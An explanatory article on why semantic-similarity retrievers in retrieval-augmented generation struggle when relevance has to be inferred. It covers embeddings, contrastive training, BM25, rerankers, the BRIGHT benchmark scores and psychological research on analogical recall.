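# Why semantic-similarity retrievers fail on reasoning tasks, and what could replace them

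## How does a retriever decide that a passage is relevant?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives a few passages from a document collection, such as Wikipedia, a company's manuals or a court's past decisions, along with each question it answers. The retriever picks these passages. It has to cut millions of passages down to perhaps ten in a fraction of a second, and the language model receives only those.

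Most retrievers rank passages by their semantic similarity to the question. A neural network turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings. This works well when a passage on the question's topic states the answer. It works much less well when the useful passage describes a method, an analogous case or a quantitative relation, because such a passage may share neither wording nor topic with the question.

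### From documents to a short list

The retriever in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) has a layout that most later systems share. It searches the English Wikipedia of December 2018, split into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each with its article's title in front. The survey *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that systems split documents because a single embedding of a long text captures the dominant themes but loses particular facts. Fixed-length passages can cut a sentence in half, so some systems let neighbouring passages overlap, and others split at paragraphs or headings.

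A neural network then embeds every passage as a vector. Karpukhin and colleagues used BERT, an early language model, to produce a vector of 768 numbers for each passage. Embedding all of Wikipedia took about 8.8 hours on eight GPUs. Building the index, a data structure for finding nearby vectors quickly, took another 8.5 hours. This work is done once, in advance, because it doesn't depend on the question.

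When a question arrives, the system embeds the question alone, looks up the passages whose embeddings lie closest to it and keeps the top k, where k is usually somewhere between a handful and a hundred. The language model gets the question and these passages as one input and writes its answer from there. (In 2020 the last step was a smaller "reader" network that copied a phrase out of one of the passages.)

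Embedding networks have since grown larger. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Alibaba language models repurposed to produce embeddings. The network processes the text followed by an end marker, and its internal state at that marker becomes the embedding, which has 1,024 to 4,096 numbers depending on the size of the model.

### What "similar" comes to mean

"Closest" usually means highest cosine similarity. For a query embedding q and a passage embedding p,

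cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The top of the fraction is the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, and dividing by it makes the score depend only on their directions. With two numbers per text instead of thousands, a query at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A passage at (8, 6) also scores 0.96, and one at (−4, 3) scores 0. Some systems, including Karpukhin and colleagues', skip the division and rank by the inner product.

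Nothing in the formula refers to meaning or relevance. Two texts lie close together because training put them there, and the usual method is contrastive training. Each training example consists of a query, a gold passage (one marked as relevant to the query) and some other passages, the negatives. Training adjusts the network to make a quantity called the InfoNCE loss small. Moreira, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron ColEmbed V2*, a report on NVIDIA's retrieval models, give it in its standard form, which with cosine as the similarity reads

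L = −log [ exp(cos(q, p⁺)/τ) / ( exp(cos(q, p⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(q, p⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here p⁺ is the gold passage, the sum runs over the negatives p⁻, and τ, the temperature, is a small constant that magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability of drawing the gold passage if each passage's chance is proportional to its exponential. Suppose τ is 0.1, the gold passage has cosine 0.8 and two negatives have 0.6 and 0.2. The three exponentials are about 2,981, 403 and 7, so the fraction is 0.88 and the loss 0.13. Nearly all of that loss comes from the negative at 0.6. The next training step will push that passage away from the query and pull the gold one closer, but will barely move the passage at 0.2 because its similarity is already low.

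A network learns most from negatives it could confuse with the gold passage. The easiest negatives to get are the gold passages of the other questions in the same training batch. In a batch of 128 questions, each question gets 127 of them, but most are about something else. Karpukhin and colleagues added one hard negative per question, a passage that shared many keywords with the question but did not contain the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, the share of questions with a passage containing the answer in the first five results rose from 55.8% to 65.8%.

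*Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (Whiteley, 2026) shows that, in an idealised case with n negatives per example, the expected training loss is (up to a constant) within order 1/n of a measure of mismatch between two searches over unseen data. One search uses the learned embeddings, and the other uses the similarity implicit in the process that produced the positive pairs. This second, ideal search favours a text according to how much likelier it is to be paired with the query than to be drawn at random. The proof assumes that queries and negatives come from the same pool, which is not true of questions and passages, and hard negatives depart from this assumption further. The practical lesson probably still holds that a retriever learns relevance only from its training pairs, and treats two texts as similar if texts like them were matched there.

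Karpukhin and colleagues trained their retriever on factual questions, each paired with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. Three of their five datasets supplied answers but no suitable passages, so they used the top keyword-search result that contained the answer, and many of these pairs share vocabulary as a result. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write queries for documents, which produced about 150 million training pairs. For a second round of training, they kept about 12 million whose cosine similarity already exceeded 0.7, which presumably removed pairs whose connection an embedding cannot yet detect. Public training sets consist mostly of short factual questions, according to *ReasonIR* (Shao, Qiao and colleagues, 2025). With training data like this, "similar" comes to mean something like "this looks like the kind of text that answers this kind of question", with a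 strong lean towards texts on the same topic.

### When the query and the passage meet

Keyword search is older than any of this and still in wide use. Its standard score is BM25, which involves no embeddings and no training. Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, a fast implementation, writes it as a sum over the words t of the query:

BM25(q, p) = Σ IDF(t) · TF(t, p) / ( TF(t, p) + k₁ (1 − b + b · |p| / L) )

TF(t, p) is the number of times the word t occurs in the passage p, |p| is the passage's length, L is the average passage length, and k₁ and b are constants, often 1.5 and 0.75. The fraction approaches 1 as a word repeats, so a tenth occurrence adds very little, and long passages gain no advantage from their length. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. In a collection of a million passages, a word that occurs in ten of them has a weight of about 11.5, and a word that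 occurs in half of them has a weight of about 0.7. A passage that contains none of the query's words scores zero, however relevant it is.

Neural retrieval models differ mainly in how early they process the query and the passage together. A single-vector retriever (also called a bi-encoder or dense retriever) encodes each separately as a vector, a single list of numbers, and only then compares the two. Because it encodes the passage before receiving the query, it can't choose which details to keep based on what the query asks for.

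A multi-vector retriever keeps one embedding per word piece, a word piece being a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, introduced the usual way of comparing them:

score(q, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(qᵢ, pⱼ)

To score a passage, the retriever finds the piece of the passage with the highest cosine similarity to each piece of the query, then adds up these similarities. *A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) describes this as a soft version of keyword matching. If the cosine were 1 for identical words and 0 for all others, the score would count the query words that appear in the passage. With real embeddings, "villain" in the passage can add most of what an exact match for "bad guy" in the query would add.

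A reranker, or cross-encoder, takes the query and passage as a single text, so every word of one can affect how the network processes every word of the other. It can detect a negation, or a condition in the query that the passage fails to meet. Zhang and colleagues' reranker is a language model that receives both texts along with an instruction, and the score depends on how likely its next word is to be "yes" rather than "no".

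The earlier a model processes the query and passage together, the less computation it can do in advance. The timings below come from two papers that used different hardware, so only the rough proportions are meaningful.

| Design | How query and passage meet | Stored in advance | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Identical words | A score for each word in each passage | 62 ms per query over 8.8 million passages (Khattab and Zaharia) |
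| Single-vector | Two finished vectors | One vector per passage | 995 queries per second over 21 million passages (Karpukhin and colleagues) |
| Multi-vector | Piece by piece | One vector per word piece | 458 ms per query over 8.8 million passages (Khattab and Zaharia) |
| Reranker | Together, as one text | Nothing | 10,700 ms per query for 1,000 passages (Khattab and Zaharia) |

The reranker's figure covers a thousand passages. At that pace, scoring all 8.8 million would take about 26 hours per query. Newer hardware is faster, but a reranker still needs one full pass through the network for each pair of question and passage. A single-vector retriever needs only one pass, for the question, and then uses an index to find the passages with the closest vectors. BM25 needs none. Lù's implementation computes every word's score for every passage in advance, so answering a query only requires looking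 up a few rows and adding them. *Hierarchical BM25* (Deshpande and Sundararaman, 2026) searches a billion documents at IBM in about 300 milliseconds by first guessing which of roughly a thousand topical groups to search, at the risk of missing a good document in another group.

Multi-vector retrieval falls in between. It needs no extra network passes at query time, but it has far more vectors to compare and store. ColBERT takes only 458 milliseconds because it first uses an index to find passages with at least one piece close to a piece of the query, then computes the full score only for those. Storage depends heavily on the material. For a million page images, Moreira and colleagues report 3.8 gigabytes with one vector per page and 8,789 gigabytes with 2,304 vectors per page. *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026), which uses smaller vectors, reports that multi-vector storage is about 100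 times larger than single-vector storage. Short text passages need less space, and Khattab and Zaharia could fit about nine million of them into a few tens of gigabytes. Multi-vector search over millions of passages is therefore feasible, and people accept the extra storage and computation because it ranks better. According to *EigenLI* (2026), small multi-vector models beat much larger single-vector ones in a number of domains. There is a separate dispute about whether a single vector is too small to hold what a hard query needs.

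The common compromise is to work in two stages. BM25 or a single-vector retriever retrieves 50 to 1,000 candidates, and a reranker then improves their order.

### How to score a ranking

Retrieval research often reports recall@k, the share of the gold passages that appear among the first k results. On MS MARCO, a collection of web passages with real queries from the Bing search engine, Khattab and Zaharia measured a recall@50 of 59.2% for BM25 and a recall@1,000 of 85.7%, which means that about one gold passage in seven was missing from the first thousand results.

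Recall ignores order within the first k. The other measure, nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), depends on order. A gold passage at rank r adds 1/log₂(r + 1) points if r is 10 or less, and 0 otherwise. nDCG@10 is the sum of these points divided by the highest total that any ordering could reach. For a query with a single gold passage, that highest total is 1/log₂(2) = 1, reached when the passage is at rank 1. At rank 3 the passage adds 1/log₂(4) = 0.5, so nDCG@10 is 0.5, which papers usually report as 50. At rank 11 nDCG@10 is 0, even though recall@20 is 100%.

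Published scores are averages over many queries, so a score of 50 can mean that the gold passage is at rank 3 every time, or that it is at rank 1 for half the queries and missing from the results for the other half. Differences of a few points are still meaningful. On one set of document pages, Moreira and colleagues' single-vector model scored 48.69. Reranking its top 50 results raised that to 54.41, close to the 55.48 of a comparable multi-vector model. Both measures also depend on the annotators, because a useful passage that nobody marked counts as a mistake.

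### A question that suits similarity ranking

Karpukhin and colleagues gave BM25 and their own single-vector retriever the question "What is the body of water between England and Ireland?" BM25's top result was a passage about the governing body of British cycling, in which "England" and "Ireland" appear repeatedly. The single-vector retriever returned a passage from the Wikipedia article on the Irish Sea. That passage doesn't contain the phrase "body of water", but it does contain "sea" and "channel", and the network had presumably learned to place these expressions near one another. Its training pairs had prepared it for this kind of match, between a short question and a passage on the same topic that contains the answer in other words.

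BM25 can outperform a single-vector retriever when a question contains a rare name. For the question of who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, BM25 retrieved a passage naming the actor, Paul Kaye, while the single-vector retriever returned a passage about a Norwegian who had played Thor Heyerdahl. Over all of Natural Questions, however, the single-vector retriever put a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better, by 68.8% to 63.2%, on SQuAD, a dataset whose annotators wrote their questions while looking at the passage and so reused its words.

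Current models do well on this kind of task. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) reports an average nDCG@10 of 64.1 for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model on ten standard retrieval sets. The model scores 87.3 on FEVER, where the goal is to find Wikipedia evidence for or against a factual claim, and 72.9 on HotpotQA, whose questions each draw on two articles. Its lowest score is 27.0 on SCIDOCS, where the gold passages for a scientific paper are the papers it cites.

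## What does a reasoning task need that a similar passage does not supply?

The passage on the Irish Sea was about the same subject as its question, it contained the answer, and a reader who didn't know the answer could learn it there. With factual questions, these three properties usually occur together, so it is easy to treat them as one. When a solver has to work the answer out, a passage can have some of these properties without the others.

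A passage is on the same topic as a question if both are about the same things. It is relevant if it contains a fact, rule or method that a correct solution uses. It is useful to a particular solver if that solver is more likely to answer correctly with it than without it.

*BRIGHT* (Su, Yen et al., 2024), a set of retrieval tests that require inference, includes a question from someone whose logs keep sprouting stems and leaves after being cut. A guide to sawing firewood is on topic but does not help answer the question, because it contains nothing about growth. A passage about the meristem, a plant tissue whose cells can divide and develop into any other tissue, explains the sprouts but shares hardly any words with the question.

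A passage can also be relevant without being useful. For a puzzle about cookie shapes, the gold passage in one of the tests is a theorem about dividing a finite set into subsets, which has nothing to do with baking. The theorem doesn't help a solver who already knows it or can't follow the notation. It is rarer for a passage to be useful without being relevant, but a worked solution to an unrelated problem might lead a language model to set out its own steps in order and make fewer mistakes.

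Annotators can judge a passage's topic and relevance by reading it, but someone has to attempt the task with and without the passage to find out whether it is useful. Su and colleagues accepted a web page as gold if their annotators agreed that it helped to reason through the question, and a solved mathematics problem if it used the same theorem as the question. Both criteria are closer to usefulness than a shared topic is, but neither measures whether a solver does better with the passage.

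### Five kinds of inferred link

*A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the term reasoning-intensive retrieval for cases in which an inference connects the question to the passage. One of its examples is whether boiled seawater is drinkable. The helpful passage explains that boiling drives off water and leaves dissolved salt behind. The solver has to add that seawater contains salt and infer that what remains in the pot is even saltier. A page advising campers to boil water to kill germs would look more similar to the question but suggest the wrong answer.

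The survey sorts these links into five kinds. Four of them come from Su and colleagues, and the numerical kind is an addition.

| Link | What the passage supplies | Question | Helpful passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | A general principle that covers the case | Why do cut logs sprout? | An account of the meristem |
| Analogical | Another problem with the same underlying solution | How do I compute the edit distance between two strings in Python? | A C++ program that does it |
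| Causal | The cause of what the question describes | Why can't I see my robot program's debug messages? | A launch file that sets the logging level to "info" by default |
| Analytical | Knowledge that fills a gap in a chain of several steps | Can I reuse the water that drains from my plant pots? | An account of how soluble salts build up and damage roots |
| Numerical | Quantities from which the solver can calculate the answer | Which bag costs $1,600? | One bag costs $2,000 and a second is 20% cheaper |

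In the numerical example, the second bag is the answer because it costs $2,000 × 0.8 = $1,600. The passage never states that number, so BM25 has nothing to match it with. A single-vector retriever embeds the passage before the question arrives, so the embedding would already have to reflect the $1,600 price, along with the $400 difference, the $3,600 total and anything else someone might calculate from the same two facts.

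These kinds of link overlap. The example of reusing plant water also relies on a general principle about salts, so it could be classed as deductive. One question can also have different kinds of link to different passages. Su and colleagues pair their cookie puzzle with a theorem (a deductive link) and, separately, with another solved problem (an analogical link).

Some inferred links are harder to spot than others. The Python and C++ programs implement the same named algorithm, so a retriever that ranks by topic has a fair chance of matching them. A competition problem from Su and colleagues' collection is much harder to match with its gold passage. In a town called Hamlet there are three times as many people as horses, three times as many ducks as people and four times as many sheep as cows, and the solver has to pick the number that can't be the total of people and animals. Each horse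 accounts for 13 inhabitants (itself, 3 people and 9 ducks) and each cow for 5, so the total must be a sum of 13s and 5s. The gold passage is about amounts of postage that no combination of certain stamps can make up. Both problems use the theorem that, for two whole numbers a and b with no common factor, the largest total that can't be made by adding a's and b's is ab − a − b, which is 47 for 13 and 5.

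### Other kinds of hard retrieval

Wei and colleagues distinguish reasoning-intensive retrieval from three other tasks that also go beyond simple matching. In multi-hop retrieval, no single document contains the whole answer. For example, one document might name a film's director and another might give the director's birthplace. In instruction-following retrieval, the query sets explicit conditions, such as asking for documents about apples that never mention technology. In long-context retrieval, a short piece of information lies in a long text, such as a book or a legal contract, and the main difficulty is the length.

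They argue that keyword matching or surface meaning is often enough for these tasks, because the query contains the features to look for. This is plausible for multi-hop questions, given how well the Qwen3 embedding model does on HotpotQA. But they overestimate BM25 in the apple example, where the word "technology" in the query would raise the scores of the very documents the user wants to exclude. Still, that user has named what to avoid, while someone asking about seawater may not know to search for salt.

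A question can also pose more than one of these difficulties. The seawater question requires several steps of inference but only one passage, which could be deep inside a chemistry textbook.

### One baking problem and two passages

The cookie puzzle shows most clearly how a similar passage can be the wrong one. Mary will bake 10 cookies, each a triangle, a circle or a square, and wants the shapes to be as varied as possible. The task is to find the smallest possible number of cookies that can have the most common shape.

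If each of the 3 shapes had at most 3 cookies, there would be at most 9 cookies, not 10. So some shape must have at least 4, and a batch of 4, 3 and 3 shows that none has to have more. The first conclusion is an instance of the pigeonhole principle: if n things go into k groups, at least one group contains at least ⌈n/k⌉ of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 10 cookies and 3 shapes, ⌈10/3⌉ = 4.

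One candidate passage is another baking problem. Yanna bakes 20 butter cookies and 40 biscuits in the morning, then 10 butter cookies and 20 biscuits in the afternoon. How many more biscuits than butter cookies did she bake? The solution is to add up each kind and subtract: 60 − 30 = 30.

The other candidate is a geometry problem about 19 points placed anywhere in a square with sides of length 1. The goal is to find how many of them a circle of diameter √2/3 can always cover. The solution divides the square into 9 smaller squares with sides of 1/3. Since ⌈19/9⌉ = 3, some small square contains at least 3 points. The circle's diameter equals the diagonal of a small square, so the circle can cover that square and all its points.

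BM25 retrieved the passage about Yanna's baking, which Su and colleagues give as an example of an unhelpful passage. BM25 gives rare words more weight, and "cookies", which occurs five times in that passage, is probably rare in a collection of 188,002 science and mathematics problems. The geometry passage shares "circle" and "square" with Mary's problem, but these words are common in such a collection, so they get less weight. An embedding trained mostly on pairs that share a topic would probably also place Yanna's problem closer to Mary's, since both are short word problems about a woman baking cookies.

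Yanna's solution doesn't help with Mary's problem, because adding or subtracting Mary's two numbers gives 13 or 7, and the answer is 4. The geometry solution contains the step that Mary's problem needs. Novick and Holyoak (1991) separate retrieving an earlier problem from two later steps, mapping its parts onto the new problem and adapting its solution. Here the points map onto cookies and the small squares onto shapes. Adapting the solution means dropping the circle, changing the numbers and adding a check that 4 can be achieved, since the geometry problem requires only a guaranteed minimum.

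The mismatch between wording and method is partly deliberate. Su and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite theorem questions as everyday scenarios without words related to the theorem, because the original questions often revealed it. A student with a textbook would often face an easier retrieval problem. A strong language model can solve Mary's problem without either passage, and an analogous case would help it only where it doesn't already know the method.

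### What people are reminded of

People have trouble retrieving analogous cases too. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a problem about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so they add up only where they meet. Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that only small groups can pass safely. He splits up his army, and the groups converge on the fortress along different roads.

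In an experiment with 143 students, 76% of those who read the fortress story proposed the converging rays, in full or in part, compared with 8% of those who read no story. A third group read about a general who divides his army in the same way, but to stage a parade that the whole country can see, and 49% of them found the solution. A story with the same method apparently helps less when the method solves a different sort of problem.

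All these readers had been told that the story might contain a hint. In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones for what looked like a memory test, then worked on the tumour problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 found the solution. Only 3 of the 15 without a hint did, and Gick and Holyoak suspect that only one of them noticed the analogy. The two groups remembered the story about equally well, so the students without a hint had the solution in memory but didn't think to use it.

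When participants read only the fortress story, 43% found the solution before any hint and 76% found it in total. The groups were small, and every experiment used the same tumour problem, which Gick and Holyoak give as a reason for caution. Bauernschmidt replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) tested what brings an old story to mind. In their second experiment, 36 students read 32 short stories. A week later they read 20 new ones and wrote down any earlier story that each new one reminded them of. In one of the original stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk called Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. Karla gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

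Each new story involved roughly the same events as one original, but the rest varied. One version of Karla's story has the same plot with different characters. A small country survives a badly aimed missile attack, sells its attacker the computers it wanted and receives a promise of peace. Another version keeps the bird and the hunter but changes the plot. An eagle gives away her feathers, and the hunter later kills her with an arrow fitted with them. Other students rated each pair of stories for similarity and for soundness, meaning how well one story would let them predict the other.

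| What the new story shares, besides events | Original recalled | Soundness (1–5) | Similarity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and plot structure | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Characters only | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| Plot structure only | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
| Neither | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

Shared characters raised recall by more than 40 percentage points, while a shared plot raised it by about 3, which was not statistically significant. Soundness depended on the plot and barely on the characters. So the students mostly recalled stories that would have been poor guides to the new one.

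A further experiment showed that students still remembered the plots. They chose which of two new stories best matched an original they had read a week before. When both new stories had characters similar to the original's, students picked the one with the right plot 82% of the time. When both had different characters, they did so only 55% of the time, close to guessing. The effect of surface similarity on recall varies in size, though. In the first experiment, stories that shared only the plot led people to recall 44% of the originals. Gentner and colleagues also cite work by Holyoak and Koh in which surface and structural similarity had about equal influence on whether people thought of the earlier problem.

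### How far the parallel with embeddings goes

Gentner and colleagues explain their results with MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"), a model that works much like a modern retrieval system. The first stage reduces each memory to a list of counts, one for each kind of object, property or relation in it, and compares it with the new situation by an inner product. The best match and everything within 10% of it go on to a second stage, which takes more computation and compares how the parts of the two situations fit together. The counts are the same for "the attack led to the gift" and "the gift led to the attack", so only the second stage can distinguish them. On nine sets of stories, the model retrieved the four types in the same order of frequency as people did.

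A first stage that uses little computation is often good enough, because everyday remindings are mostly mundane. In an example from Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994), a bicycle reminds someone of another bicycle. Such a stage is also often good enough for matching factual questions to passages on their topic. The experiments make it less surprising that a fast search over many items misses analogies, and they suggest that finding a case and judging it can depend on different kinds of similarity.

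They don't show that embeddings must fail for the same reason. An embedding comes from a network that processes the whole text in order, so it could in principle reflect who did what to whom, which a list of counts can't. The students also rated stories with the same plot as more similar than stories with the same characters (4.09 versus 3.40). A retriever that matched their ratings would rank the missile story above the story of the ungrateful hunter. Whether a trained retriever does so depends on its training pairs.

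The hint experiment resembles retrieval even less. Without a hint, most students did not think to search their memory for a useful story, whereas a retriever runs a search for every query. The students with a hint had only three stories to choose from, so we can learn little from their success about finding an analogous case among millions of passages.

Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) report in *Reviving inert knowledge* that people are mostly reminded of past events by surface features, such as characters and settings, but that abstracting the structure analogous cases share helps people retrieve past events by that structure.

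## How do retrievers score when relevance has to be inferred?

Much of what researchers know about retrieval through inferred links comes from BRIGHT, the collection of tests behind the cookie puzzle and the sprouting logs. In its latest version it has 1,384 queries in 12 sets. (The version that Su and colleagues presented at a conference in 2025 had 1,398.)

Seven of the sets come from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and cover biology, earth science, economics, psychology, robotics, sustainable living and programming. Answers there often link to supporting web pages. Su and colleagues collected these pages, kept those their annotators accepted as helpful, and split them into passages. They also added hard negatives, which are unhelpful pages on the same topics.

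The other five sets don't depend on links. One uses exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and its gold passages are solved exercises that need the same algorithm. Another asks for programs in Pony, a little-used programming language, and its gold passages are the parts of the manual that explain the necessary syntax. The AoPS set pairs mathematics competition problems with others that can be solved using the same theorem. The last two sets start from TheoremQA, a collection of university-level questions. In one, the retriever has to find other questions that use the same theorem, and in the other it has to find the theorem itself.

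The queries are far longer than a typical web search. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a reproduction and audit of the benchmark, reports that questions from five of the forums average about 55 to 88 words, while robotics questions average about 200. The longest robotics question has 1,594 words.

### The scores of 2024

When BRIGHT appeared, Salesforce's SFR-Embedding-Mistral led the main public ranking of embedding models, with an average nDCG@10 of 59.0 on standard retrieval sets. On BRIGHT it scored 18.3. If each query had only one relevant passage, a retriever that always ranked it tenth would score 28.9.

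Alibaba's gte-Qwen1.5-7B scored 22.5 on the original questions, the highest of the retrievers that Su and colleagues tested. The paper's text gives 24.3, but its table and the leaderboard both give 22.5. BM25 scored 14.5, slightly above the widely used embedding model BGE-large at 13.7. BM25's score rose to 27.0 when the query was reasoning written by GPT-4.

Su and colleagues' BM25 figure comes from an unusual implementation that applies the BM25 formula to the query as well as the passage, so rare words count twice and repeating a word in the question adds little to its weight. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues got 14.8 on BRIGHT this way and 13.7 with standard BM25. On 18 standard retrieval sets, applying the formula to the query lowered the average from 42.5 to 40.9. BRIGHT's keyword baseline is a little stronger than standard BM25, but the difference is too small to affect the overall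 comparison.

### Twelve sets with little in common

The averages hide large differences between the sets. The scores below are from Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, who ran all three retrievers on the original questions. BM25 is in its stronger form, BGE-large is a general-purpose single-vector retriever, and ReasonEmbed-4B is a single-vector retriever trained to find links that have to be inferred.

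| Set | Passages to search | BM25 | BGE-large | ReasonEmbed-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 57,359 | 19.7 | 12.4 | 54.5 |
| Earth science | 121,249 | 27.9 | 25.5 | 54.0 |
| Economics | 50,220 | 15.2 | 16.6 | 34.4 |
| Psychology | 52,835 | 12.7 | 18.1 | 46.1 |
| Robotics | 61,961 | 13.9 | 12.3 | 34.6 |
| Stack Overflow (programming) | 107,081 | 18.6 | 11.0 | 35.9 |
| Sustainable living | 60,792 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 37.0 |
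| LeetCode | 413,932 | 25.0 | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| Pony | 7,894 | 7.9 | 3.4 | 12.0 |
| AoPS (competition mathematics) | 188,002 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 11.3 |
| TheoremQA, similar questions | 188,002 | 10.4 | 14.1 | 40.7 |
| TheoremQA, theorems | 23,839 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 45.5 |
| Average | | 14.8 | 13.8 | 36.9 |

Competition mathematics is the hardest set for ReasonEmbed and close to the hardest for the other two. Special training raised the score for finding theorems from about 5 to 45.5, but raised the score for competition problems only from about 6 to 11.3. The size of the collection can't explain the low scores on competition problems, because ReasonEmbed scores 40.7 on the TheoremQA questions, which have an equally large collection. The method may be harder to recognize from the text of a competition problem. The gold labels may also miss more of the problems that would help.

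Two retrievers with the same average can have different strengths, so the average is a poor guide to choosing one for a code base. *CRE-T1 Preview Technical Report* (Wang, Jiao and Liu, 2026) describes T1-4B, a model that writes out some reasoning about the question before it produces the embedding. It averages 37.1, practically the same as ReasonEmbed-4B. But it scores 31.9 on Pony, where ReasonEmbed scores 12.0, and only 14.9 on LeetCode, where ReasonEmbed scores 37.1 and even BM25 reaches 25.0.

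### The standing in late 2026

The official leaderboard ranks every kind of system in one list, which makes it hard to tell whether retrievers themselves have improved. In June 2025, Jataware's XRR2 took first place with 40.3, and most of the entries just below it used query rewriting or a reranker. The highest entry that was plainly a retriever on its own was ByteDance's Seed1.5-Embedding, eleventh with 27.2. By February 2026, according to Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, the top three included ReasonEmbed-4B and DIVER-Retriever-4B, another retriever trained for inferred links. Those entries were probably longer pipelines built on the two retrievers, which score only 37.1 and 28.9 on their own.

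Wei and colleagues list single retrievers separately from longer pipelines. The table below combines their figures with those from the leaderboard, T1 and AURA. AURA, a model from *Learning When to Think* (2026), decides for each question whether to reason before embedding it.

| System | What it does with a question | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Matches keywords | 14.5 |
| gte-Qwen1.5-7B | Embeds it | 22.5 |
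| ReasonIR-8B | Embeds it | 24.4 |
| Seed1.5-Embedding | Embeds it | 27.2 |
| DIVER-Retriever-4B | Embeds it | 28.9 |
| ReasonEmbed-8B | Embeds it | 38.1 |
| AURA | Reasons where useful, then embeds | 34.7 |
| T1-4B | Reasons, then embeds | 37.1 |
| GroupRank-32B | GPT-4 rewriting, DIVER-Retriever-4B, reranking | 39.2 |
| DIVER, full pipeline | Rewriting, retrieval, reranking | 46.8 |
| INF-X-Retriever | Rewriting, retrieval | 63.4 |

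A retriever that uses a single embedding per text can therefore score about 38, more than twice what the leading general-purpose model scored in 2024. General-purpose models have not improved in the same way. In *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* (2026), the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model scores 14.0 and BGE-M3, a successor of BGE-large, scores 11.4. Most of the progress seems to have come from training aimed at this kind of retrieval, so an organisation that picks its embedding model from a general ranking benefits little from it.

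The best pipeline scores 63.4 on BRIGHT, which is about what the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averages on standard retrieval sets. Extra computation doesn't always raise scores much. GroupRank-32B scores about one point more than ReasonEmbed-8B but takes about 1,100 times as much computation, by Wei and colleagues' estimate. INF-X-Retriever is 16.6 points ahead of the next pipeline without any reranker.

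Systems that search repeatedly also score well. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) reports averages of 53.36 for RARG+, a search agent that runs on the language model GPT-5.4-mini, and 52.89 for a rival agent, NeMo. The 50.55 reported for a related agent, RARG++, is the mean of four scores, so the other two averages apparently also cover only four sets and shouldn't be ranked with averages over more sets.

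Gaps of a point or two between papers mean little, because the same model can score differently in each. E5-Mistral, a Microsoft embedding model, scores 17.9 on the official leaderboard and 16.5 in *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval*. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) therefore treats scores from earlier papers as context, not as a controlled comparison. Comparisons can also be selective. Among the baselines that AURA's developers ran without added reasoning, the strongest scored 28.9, although ReasonEmbed-4B had already reached 37.1.

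### How much of the difficulty comes from broken passages?

Many of the passages cut from web pages are useless because they are nearly empty or repeat other passages. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that 36.5% of the 61,961 passages in the robotics set have fewer than five words, including 3.6% that have none. In the Stack Overflow set, 38% are extra copies of other passages. Invisible characters can also change a text's embedding. When the researchers removed the blank space at the end of one mathematics problem, the cosine similarity between its embedding and the one produced by the DIVER developers' code fell from 0.9998 to 0.87.

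Other passages break off mid-thought. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *BRIGHT+*, give the example of a text about rising prices that stops after "Since then, it" and continues in the next passage. A retriever that embeds the two halves separately may represent neither well, however good it is at inferring links.

Chen and colleagues used language models to repair the seven StackExchange sets. The models removed menus, banners and login links, then divided each page into as few coherent passages as possible. This reduced the number of passages from 511,497 to 18,187. Chen and colleagues ran the same four retrievers on the original and repaired sets.

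| Retriever | Original seven sets | BRIGHT+ |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.2 | 17.7 |
| BGE | 15.2 | 31.5 |
| GritLM-7B | 20.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen embedding model (7B) | 22.8 | 42.6 |

Better passage splitting roughly doubled the neural retrievers' scores. The Qwen model scored 45.2 with the new passage boundaries and no cleaning, but stayed at 22.8 with cleaning and the old boundaries.

The gains on BRIGHT+ don't establish that bad data caused half of the original difficulty, because BRIGHT+ also has 28 times fewer passages, which leaves each gold passage with far fewer competitors. If the repair had deleted competitors at random, a gold passage at rank 100 would have moved up to about rank 4 or 5. The smaller corpus can't explain all of the gains, since BM25 had the same advantage and hardly improved. But the full procedure also used BRIGHT's annotations to separate the gold parts of each page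 from the rest, then cleaned the gold parts cautiously and everything else aggressively. Nobody running a real system could do this, because they wouldn't know which passages future questions will need. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on these annotations.

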